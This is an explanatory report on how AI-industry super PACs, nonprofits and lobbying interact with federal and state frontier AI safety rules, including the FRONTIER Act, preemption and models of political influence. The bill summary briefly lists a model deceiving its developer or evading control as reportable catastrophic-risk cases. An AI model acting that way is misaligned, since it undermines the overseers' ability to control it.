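# AI-industry political money and the direction of AI safety rules in the United States

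## AI safety rules in the United States and what a change of direction would mean

AI safety rules are laws and orders that aim to prevent severe harm by putting duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Developers must typically publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to a government office and let outsiders audit their work. In the United States, the binding rules have so far come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law, and all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has several competing drafts but has not passed a law.

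While legislators worked on these texts, AI companies, their investors and their critics began spending heavily on American politics. Whether that money changes the direction of the rules depends partly on what counts as a change, and deciding that requires some detail about the rules.

### What the rules ask of developers

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Laws usually identify them by computing power and revenue. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill is a useful example because it contains nearly every kind of duty now under discussion. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

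The bill targets "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

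The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). "Large" developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. "Very large" developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed assessor that judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. This assessment matters because a company with a weak framework can pass the compliance audit just by following it.

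Under the bill, the assessor's standard treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard therefore allows more risk for models with greater anticipated benefits.

A company that breached these duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

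### Why both the states and Congress write them

States have general authority to legislate for the safety of their residents and can do so without waiting for Congress, which has been slow. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means support from both parties. In July 2026, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled despite cross-party agreement that something should be done. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, records the FRONTIER Act's referral to committee on 23 July and no later step. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a rival House outline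 the same day.

Some analysts see a benefit in states having acted first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches. Supporters of a single national law see mostly drawbacks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of them is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

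### Preemption, floors and ceilings

When a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, lawyers call it preemption. The power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, when courts infer that intent from the statute's structure and purpose.

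How much preemption limits the states depends on its form. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a federal floor. States may not set weaker pollution standards than the federal one, but they may set stricter ones, and many do. A federal ceiling bars state laws on the subject, including those more protective than the federal law.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring more kinds of incident reports than it would itself require. Suppose New York required developers to report every material failure of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed. The bill requires developers to report a list of critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A safeguard failure that caused no harm is not on that list.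 If the federal law were a floor, New York's rule would stand and developers would owe both sets of reports. But section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, which the bill expressly defines to include a "material failure of a safety mitigation". New York could not enforce its rule, and the bill would not require developers to report the harmless failures that the rule had covered.

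A court might read the word "new" in section 9 as sparing duties that predate the federal law. Trahan's office evidently reads it differently, since its summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. States would lose the power to write their own duties on catastrophic risk, but they could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI systems and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue to enforce many of the federal duties.

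The same choice has divided Congress over data privacy. According to IAPP's *Ceiling or floor*, supporters of a ceiling point to the administrative burden of many differing state laws. That burden is real for companies that operate nationwide. Whether a ceiling is worth it depends on how demanding the federal rule is when it passes and whether Congress will later update it.

### Four dimensions of direction

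The direction of AI safety rules means whether they become more or less binding on developers. How fast the rules pass doesn't affect direction, and neither does their wording unless it changes what a developer must do. Direction has four measurable dimensions: whether binding duties exist at all; how demanding they are in audits, penalties and powers to order corrections; whom they cover; and whether federal law lets states set stricter rules.

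Three federal texts from 2026 show how the dimensions can vary independently. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describe its terms. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters obtained from people close to the talks.

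| Dimension | June House draft | July FRONTIER Act | September Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | A duty of care: design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
| How demanding | Independent verification; up to $1 million a day | Yearly audits; licensed verification; up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Government power to block a release, open to challenge in court |
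| Whom they cover | Large developers: over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Large developers: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling on state rules for model development, for three years | Ceiling on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date in the clause | Would override state AI laws; scope unpublished |

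The difference in the coverage row affects which companies count as large developers, even among those that have trained a frontier model. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count under the July bill but not the June draft. An established software firm that earns $600 million a year and spent $800 million on AI over the same period would count under the June draft but not the July bill. The July bill would also let regulators raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

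The last row is harder to score. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the July bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill's preemption does cover less subject matter, but it would last longer than the June draft's, which would have lapsed after three years. There is no formula for combining the four dimensions into a single number, so anyone who claims that the rules "got weaker" should specify on which dimension, for which developers, and in which states.

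### Why counting laws misleads

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same complaint to Roll Call, saying the draft turned the current floor into a ceiling. On that reading, enacting the draft as it stood would have given the United States its most important AI safety law but reduced safety on balance.

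A bill can also be weakened before it passes while keeping its title and sponsors, and the tally would still count it as one law enacted. If a committee removed section 5, on independent verification, from the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would still publish safety frameworks and pay auditors to confirm that they followed them, but no licensed assessor would check whether the frameworks were adequate.

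The failure of a federal bill is just as hard to interpret, because state laws then stay in force and developers may face stricter rules than if the bill had passed. Passing a law also doesn't settle how it will work in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that the state's choices in implementing it have consequences across the country and abroad.

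### The legal forms of political money

Money reaches politics through channels with different rules. Federal law caps direct contributions to a federal candidate at $3,500 per person per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may sponsor a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary contributions from staff and shareholders and gives them to candidates, also within limits. States set their own rules for state races, and some let companies give directly to candidates.

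A super PAC may raise unlimited sums, including from companies, and spend them on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its spending, mostly on advertising, counts as independent expenditure. Leading the Future, the best-known group opposed to stricter AI regulation, works through a network of super PACs. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told WYSU that in earlier election cycles Silicon Valley's money came mainly from executives' personal donations and corporate PACs, and called the new approach "a real experiment".

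Certain nonprofits can also spend on politics, provided it is not their main purpose, and they generally don't have to name their donors. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing lists the nonprofit, and its donors can remain anonymous. Donors can also disclose their gifts voluntarily, as the AI company Anthropic did when it gave to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter AI rules.

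Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence laws or rules. Federal law does not limit spending on it, and lobbyists report it separately from election spending. Their reports list sums, issues and bill numbers, but not what the lobbyist asked for. This makes it hard to study whether lobbyists are seeking stricter or looser safety rules, since they might ask for a change to a revenue threshold or to the definition of an incident.

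### Compared with what?

Any claim that money changed the rules requires a comparison. Comparing the rules before and after the spending began in 2025 can't isolate the money's effect, because too much else changed. Bullock describes a marked shift in the policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Trump administration officials who had dismissed the security risks for months changed course. Rules that tightened after April may have done so despite the money. Comparing the rules with donors' wish lists can't isolate its effect either, since donors can ask for what legislators already meant to do.

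Political money changed the direction of AI safety rules if the actual rules differ, on at least one of the four dimensions, from those the same legislators would have written in the same months, facing the same models and voters, if nobody had spent the money. Nobody can observe those alternative rules, so the evidence will always be indirect. The comparison also depends on whose spending is excluded. If one side's spending would have removed an audit requirement and the other side's spending saved it, excluding both leaves the law unchanged, while excluding only one changes the estimate of what the other did.

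One claim is that money buys favourable rules. Officials might change their positions in return for support (exchange) or to avoid having money spent against them (deterrence), or money might change who holds office (selection). Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, described deterrence to WYSU, saying that whichever side wins a race can use the victory to threaten other candidates.

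A rival claim, amplification, is that money goes to officials who already agree with the donor and helps them do more, without changing anyone's position. Others argue that public opinion limits the influence of money, at least when voters are paying attention to the issue. A related claim is that the limit comes from safety advocates who work with both parties and now have large donors of their own.

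## Who gives the money, how much, and through which channels

Two networks account for most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future opposes stricter rules for developers and wants a single national standard instead of state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using data from Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's tracking project. Other published totals, which mostly count different things, run from $43 million to "hundreds of millions".

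### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its founding backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. They announced more than $100 million in funding and a plan to elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale". Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a network of super PACs that the crypto industry used in 2024.

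The main super PAC buys few ads itself. It passes money to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that each group had received $20 million of the roughly $52 million the super PAC had paid out. The split lets the same donors appeal to both Democratic and Republican voters. A Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while an American Mission ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. By September, Think Big had spent $17.1 million on federal races and American Mission $10.9 million, according to White, in *Tech Influence Watch*.

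Other parts of the network operate outside federal campaigns. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported the creation of Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs ads for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. The main super PAC gave $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

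The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that they support candidates who will advance "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls that phrase an industry euphemism for blocking the enforcement of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports the industry's argument that 50 different regimes would slow development and help China. The network's stated aim is therefore much clearer on preemption than on how demanding the national rules should be. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that the network has backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard to replace the state laws.

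Very few people supply the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to do so and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group represented its views. Brockman describes the gift as personal, so it would be wrong to count it as OpenAI's spending, though some employees saw it as the company's leadership trying to block regulation.

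Hashim and Irwin report that the super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that a spokesman for Conway said the investor regretted donating.

### Public First

Public First is centred on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which raises most of the money and passes some of it to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Brad Carson, a former congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded the group. It says it works with politicians of any party who are serious about AI safeguards.

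Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, both on the same condition. Anthropic (2026) says that the money supports only public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. Many observers had assumed that the first gift could be used to influence elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* points out. The condition would seem to allow projects like Public First Action's $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

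The condition does not fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. Election work may not be such a nonprofit's main purpose, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on education, it may therefore spend up to about $40 million more of other donors' money on campaigns. Transformer notes that the workable limit may be much lower than half, so the group might not be able to spend that much.

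So far the group has stayed well below it, at least in its gifts to its own super PACs. According to Koltai's figures, the group gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, or $24.3 million in all. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift came later, so the total should now be at least $100 million.

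People who work at AI companies also give in their own names, without Anthropic's condition. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

### Meta and the smaller groups

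The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including the legislature and the comptroller. Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over how to regulate them, so the spending may have had little to do with AI safety rules. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new group with links to the AI industry bought ads in Delaware's Democratic primary for attorney general.

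Several other groups appeared in 2026. Building the Future, which Hashim and Irwin describe as Leading the Future's new super PAC, promotes data centres. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help.

On the other side, Guardrails Alliance campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Democratic organisers founded it and tech workers fund it. In July, some OpenAI staff announced that they were jointly giving it over $200,000, which puts them in opposition to a super PAC that their company's president had helped launch. Another new safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October.

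The table gives the most recent dated figures for the larger groups. Its rows overlap because each network's central organisation funds the arms below it.

| Group | Raised | Spent or passed on | Unspent | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (main super PAC) | About $75 million by 30 September | About $52 million by 2 November, mostly to its arms | $31.5 million on 30 June | NOTUS; Axios; Axios; Koltai |
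| Think Big and American Mission | $20 million each from the main super PAC by 2 November | $28 million on federal races by September | $34 million across the whole network, in the latest report before 26 October | Koltai; White; Sataua |
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | More than $80 million by 30 June, then $20 million from Anthropic | $24.3 million to its super PACs by 2 November | More than $50 million in April | Axios; Anthropic; Koltai; Axios |
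| Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values | $27.6 million from affiliates by 2 November | $15.5 million by September (Jobs and Democracy only) | About $1.6 million on 30 June | Koltai; White; Axios |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.65 million in new gifts, announced 15 October | $1.2 million by 16 October | Nearly $400,000 on 30 June | Hashim and Irwin; Axios |

### Why the published totals differ

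The $75 million in the first row is lower than the figure in most accounts. Koltai gives $125 million, as does a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog on election spending, filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May. But the super PAC reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and nothing in the third, which comes to about $75 million. In the second quarter, its balance fell from about $51 million to $31.5 million while it transferred $20 million to its arms, which leaves almost no room for new donations.

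The other $50 million is probably a double count. The complaint's list of donors shows $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $50 million from their firm, but a campaign filing can list a partnership's gift once under the firm and again under the partners. The cash position fits that explanation. A super PAC that had received $125 million and paid out $52 million would still hold $73 million, more than twice what the entire network reported in October.

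A committee's total also differs from its network's total. In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still held $70 million. (The match with the complaint's figure seems to be a coincidence, since the two were calculated differently.) NOTUS compared those claims with the filings, which showed that the main super PAC, Think Big, and American Mission together held just under $50 million. The other $20 million or so must have been elsewhere, most likely in Build American AI, which does not report to the FEC in the same way. By April the network was claiming more than $140 million. Some of that may have been pledges, including the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived.

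Some totals count gifts and others count spending on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That figure includes unspent money and money for purposes other than elections, and it may repeat the double count in the organisation's earlier complaint. The $79 million figure covers only spending on congressional seats. White warns against adding contributions, cash on hand and expenditures together, because they are the same dollars at three stages.

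Her project also tracks the crypto industry. The project's front page showed $131.3 million in direct spending on federal elections in September, and the largest spender listed was a crypto committee. Treating that total as AI money considerably overstates the AI industry's spending.

The total also depends on the date of the count. By 22 June, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, had counted $43.3 million in AI super PAC spending on congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Transformer's count passed $50 million four days later. Fortune (2026) reported that this included $22 million from groups that oppose heavier regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that favour it. The groups opposing heavier regulation had spent less on elections by then, although their published funds were larger.

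Growth then slowed sharply. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. These sums total about $59 million, so roughly $20 million of the $79 million came from other groups, the last week of the campaign or differences in method. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single House primary in New York, where the candidate Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law.

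Finally, the $79 million excludes spending on state races, including the $1.2 million from Meta's PAC in Texas and the $3 million that went to the Florida committee. These sums are small compared with the federal ones, but the binding AI safety rules so far are state laws, and a million dollars can buy a much larger share of the advertising in a state legislative primary than in a U.S. Senate race.

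### Lobbying

The growth in lobbying began well before the election money. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours AI regulation, counts lobbyists whose federal disclosures mention AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. There were 1,332 in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The biggest annual increases came in 2023 and 2024, before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. The number of clients rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. A comparison that excludes the super PAC money must therefore still include a large corporate lobbying effort.

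The leading lobbyists and the leading election donors are mostly different organisations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce hired the most people to lobby on AI in 2025 (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Amazon had 48 and Google 45. None of these five appears on the list of Leading the Future's donors in the May complaint. The main exception is Andreessen Horowitz, which had 42 lobbyists and whose founders also gave election money. OpenAI and Anthropic, which dominate coverage of the elections, are not on Public Citizen's list of the biggest employers of AI lobbyists, where the lowest count is 28.

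Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairs that Tanglis and O'Grady counted in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the other 18%. Election money was split much more evenly between the two camps, and by June the safety groups were ahead. If money has influence through lobbying as well as campaigns, the election totals make the two sides look more evenly matched than they are.

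Headcounts are a crude measure, though. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and a hospital association lobbying on AI in medical billing counts the same as a frontier developer lobbying on audits. The search also misses anyone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres. Dollar figures would not solve the problem, because a company's quarterly report gives one sum for all the issues it lobbied on. Meta's total, for example, covers AI along with all its other federal lobbying. Nobody can work out from these reports how much was spent on AI safety rules and compare it with the $79 million. State lobbying is even harder to add up, because each state keeps its own register and decides what lobbyists must report.

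### What the filings leave out

The largest gap concerns donors to nonprofits. According to NOTUS, Build American AI can run ads criticising a named candidate's record on AI and, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total.

Much more of the money on the safety side comes from anonymous donors. Jobs and Democracy received $15.4 million from Public First Action, and the filings name only that nonprofit as the source. As of April, Public First Action had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million it had raised by the end of June, so about three-quarters came from other sources. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the practice. It acknowledges that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with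 undisclosed donors, Build American AI, but says this is not the network's main tool for influencing elections.

This gap also distorts comparisons between the two sides. On 30 June, Leading the Future's main super PAC held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs together held about $2.1 million. Axios concluded that the safety groups were far behind in fundraising. But Carson had said in April that the nonprofit Public First Action alone had more than $50 million in cash. The super PAC filings would not show that money until the nonprofit transferred it, and no public record confirms the figure.

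Leading the Future's disclosure problem concerns the people it pays. American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million through a company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both companies are registered in Delaware. Campaign Legal Center states in its complaint, which covers roughly the first $10.5 million, that both were formed on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. Think Big sent Lantern 96.8% of its spending in that period. The services on the invoices range from television production to text messages and, in Summit Ridge's case, banking fees.

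Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies are clearing houses that conceal the real vendors, and that the law requires the super PACs to name the firms that did the work. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. The complaint does not allege that the companies hide donors. Vendor names matter because a consultant who works for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports can be a sign of illegal coordination. The FEC cannot currently settle the dispute because it does not have enough commissioners to act on complaints.

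The timing of reports leaves a smaller gap in disclosure. Building the Future had reported no donations as of 30 September, then spent $400,000 on ads in the South Carolina Senate race. The money for the ads came in after the reporting deadline, so voters could not look up the donors' names before judging the ads.

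## The claim that money buys favourable rules

Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said in its statement *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary* that technology companies had learned from the crypto industry's 2024 campaign that "big spending in politics pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation". The statement came out in August 2025, the week Leading the Future launched. Her colleague Claypool (2026) developed the argument in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*. He describes super PACs that put one industry's interests ahead of either party's and spend in both parties' primaries, so party loyalty doesn't protect a legislator. In his account, these industries use their money "to discipline sitting lawmakers and candidates".

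Claypool counted $517 million in corporate gifts to super PACs in federal filings up to the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole 2024 cycle. AI and Big Tech companies gave $60 million of that, or about 12%. After the second-quarter filings, Public Citizen (2026) raised the overall total to $650 million. Claypool adds that Meta is putting $65 million into super PACs for state races to oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation.

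Demand Progress, a campaign group that tracks Leading the Future's spending, accuses AI's biggest names of "trying to buy politicians who will kill AI safeguards". The donors also want to affect policy, though they describe their purpose in milder terms. Leading the Future's leaders have presented the network as a "counterforce" to people who want to slow AI down, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

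Both sides therefore agree about what the money is for, but that doesn't show whether it works. Claypool writes that lawmakers' fear "lets corporate power thrive", but his evidence is the size and design of the spending. He does not name a legislator who changed position on an AI safety rule. For the claim to hold, the money has to change what the law says. This could happen if officials trade their positions for support, give way to threats, lose their seats to someone friendlier to the industry, or spend more time listening to donors.

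### Exchange

A legislator who sells a vote for cash commits bribery, so donors and candidates normally rely on shared expectations instead. A donor makes its wishes public. A candidate who wants help adopts the donor's position, the donor's super PAC responds by buying ads, and both sides expect the arrangement to continue after the election. They never need to discuss it, so the super PAC can stay within the ban on coordination.

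The best-known economic model of exchange concerns tariffs. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, describe industries that bid for trade protection with campaign support. In simplified form, the government picks the policy that gives the highest value of

G = C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is public welfare, and a is the weight that officials put on welfare. If a is 5, officials would give up $5 in contributions to prevent a $1 loss of welfare. W adds up everybody's gains and losses, including those of the donors.

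The same reasoning can apply to an audit rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping a yearly audit would save developers $100 million and cost everyone else $130 million in expected harm. Welfare would fall by $30 million. If a is 1, officials would drop the audit for any contribution above $30 million. Developers would pay up to $100 million, so a deal is possible. If a is 5, officials would want at least $150 million, which is more than developers would save, so the audit stays.

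Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, estimated the weight, *a*, from the trade barriers that protected 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They used PAC contributions to classify industries as politically organised or unorganised. Then they compared how much of each industry's imports non-tariff barriers, such as antidumping duties, covered, and worked out which weight best explained the pattern. On a scale where the weights on welfare and contributions add up to 1, welfare got about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02, so *a* is roughly 49. The 95% confidence interval for the welfare weight, 0.97 to 0.99, corresponds to values of *a* from about 32 to 99.

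If officials gave welfare a weight of 49, they would want $1.47 billion to drop the audit in the example. Developers with $100 million at stake could pay only for changes that reduce welfare by about $2 million or less. However, the model counts a developer's dollar the same as anyone else's. If dropping the audit cost the public $102 million and saved developers $100 million, welfare would fall by only $2 million, and officials would accept $98 million to do it. A high weight on welfare therefore blocks wasteful favours much more reliably than transfers from the public to the donor.

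The contribution needed to have the audit dropped also depends heavily on how much harm officials believe it prevents. If lobbyists persuaded them that it prevented only $101 million of harm rather than $130 million, the contribution needed would fall from $1.47 billion to $49 million. Nobody can measure the expected harm from a frontier model nearly that precisely, so a developer may gain far more by arguing about the size of the risk than by contributing money.

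Goldberg and Maggi rejected the hypothesis that officials care only about welfare, so contributions had some influence in their model. But they inferred the high weight on welfare largely from low American trade barriers, which might have had other causes. Their data also predate super PACs by decades, and an average over 107 industries is weak evidence of what a determined industry can get from a legislature on one issue.

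For example, *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) cites a government estimate that the federal sugar programme earned the industry $1 billion in 1998 and cost consumers $2 billion. If officials weighted welfare 49 times as heavily as contributions, they would have demanded around $49 billion in contributions to accept the net welfare loss of $1 billion. (Chamon and Kaplan put the ratio at 98 to 1, which doesn't match weights of 0.98 and 0.02.) The industry gave $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Either officials care far less about people who buy sugar than about welfare in general, or something besides contributions keeps the programme going.

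It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a donor has traded money for policy. Claypool reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that backs President Trump. In 2025 Trump issued an executive order attempting to bar states from regulating AI. While the White House was preparing the order, Public Citizen urged the administration to stop putting the profits of Trump's "biggest Big Tech backers" first. The gift and the order are consistent with a trade, but also with Trump already wanting the policy and the Brockmans supporting him for that reason.

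### Deterrence

Chamon and Kaplan's own explanation for sugar is that officials respond to money that donors never spend. Suppose an interest group gives the stronger of two candidates $2,000 and tells her that it will give her opponent $10,000 if she rejects its policy. She would lose $2,000 and face a rival with $10,000 more if she refused, so she concedes about as much as she would for a $12,000 gift. Her opponent also has a reason to concede, because the group can give her $10,000 rather than $2,000 if he refuses. He therefore offers about what an $8,000 gift would buy. The group spends $2,000 and gets about as much support as $20,000 in gifts would buy.

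If a race is close enough, the group may not have to spend anything. Both candidates support its policy because the group would fund the opponent of whoever refused first. In a lopsided race, the group does better by paying the likely winner and threatening only her. The group always threatens to spend as much as it can, because it spends nothing if the threat works.

If the model is right, spending totals like those for the AI super PACs understate the donors' influence, possibly by a lot. Chamon and Kaplan estimate that 11 sugar PACs with money in reserve could have made a $110,000 threat against each House winner in 1998. For 435 seats, that is $48 million, or 40 times what the industry's PACs gave in House races. Their calculation stays within the legal limits on gifts to candidates. Independent expenditures have no such limit, and court decisions in 2010 let companies fund them freely.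 In the model, this change can only increase interest groups' influence, but large groups might spend less because they could rely more on threats.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They treated PACs that gave substantial sums to both parties as special interests and PACs that mostly backed one party as partisan groups. The special interests very rarely funded both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts. They gave an average of about $182,000 (in 2010 dollars) to candidates who won easily and $133,000 to candidates in close races. Partisan groups gave more to candidates in close races, averaging $161,000, compared with $112,000 for those who won easily.

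These patterns fit the theory, but they would also fit donors who never threaten anyone and only want the goodwill of whoever will hold office. The evidence of threats is anecdotal. After many Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the tobacco industry, its PACs cut the Democratic share of their gifts from 49% in 1990 to 21% by the 1998 cycle. This suggests that donors do punish legislators, but it doesn't show that any legislator gave in to avoid punishment.

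Leading the Future's reserves look like the kind of threat Chamon and Kaplan model. In July, Axios pointed out that roughly $31 million in the bank gave the network plenty of room to expand before November. The same money can worry many legislators at once, since each can imagine all of it being spent against them. But if 60 legislators defied the network together, it could spend only about $500,000 against each. Deterrence should therefore work best on the lone sponsor of an unpopular bill and worst on a large cross-party majority. The model also includes only one interest group, whereas Public First is a second network, and a legislator who expects it to answer every attack has less reason to fear one.

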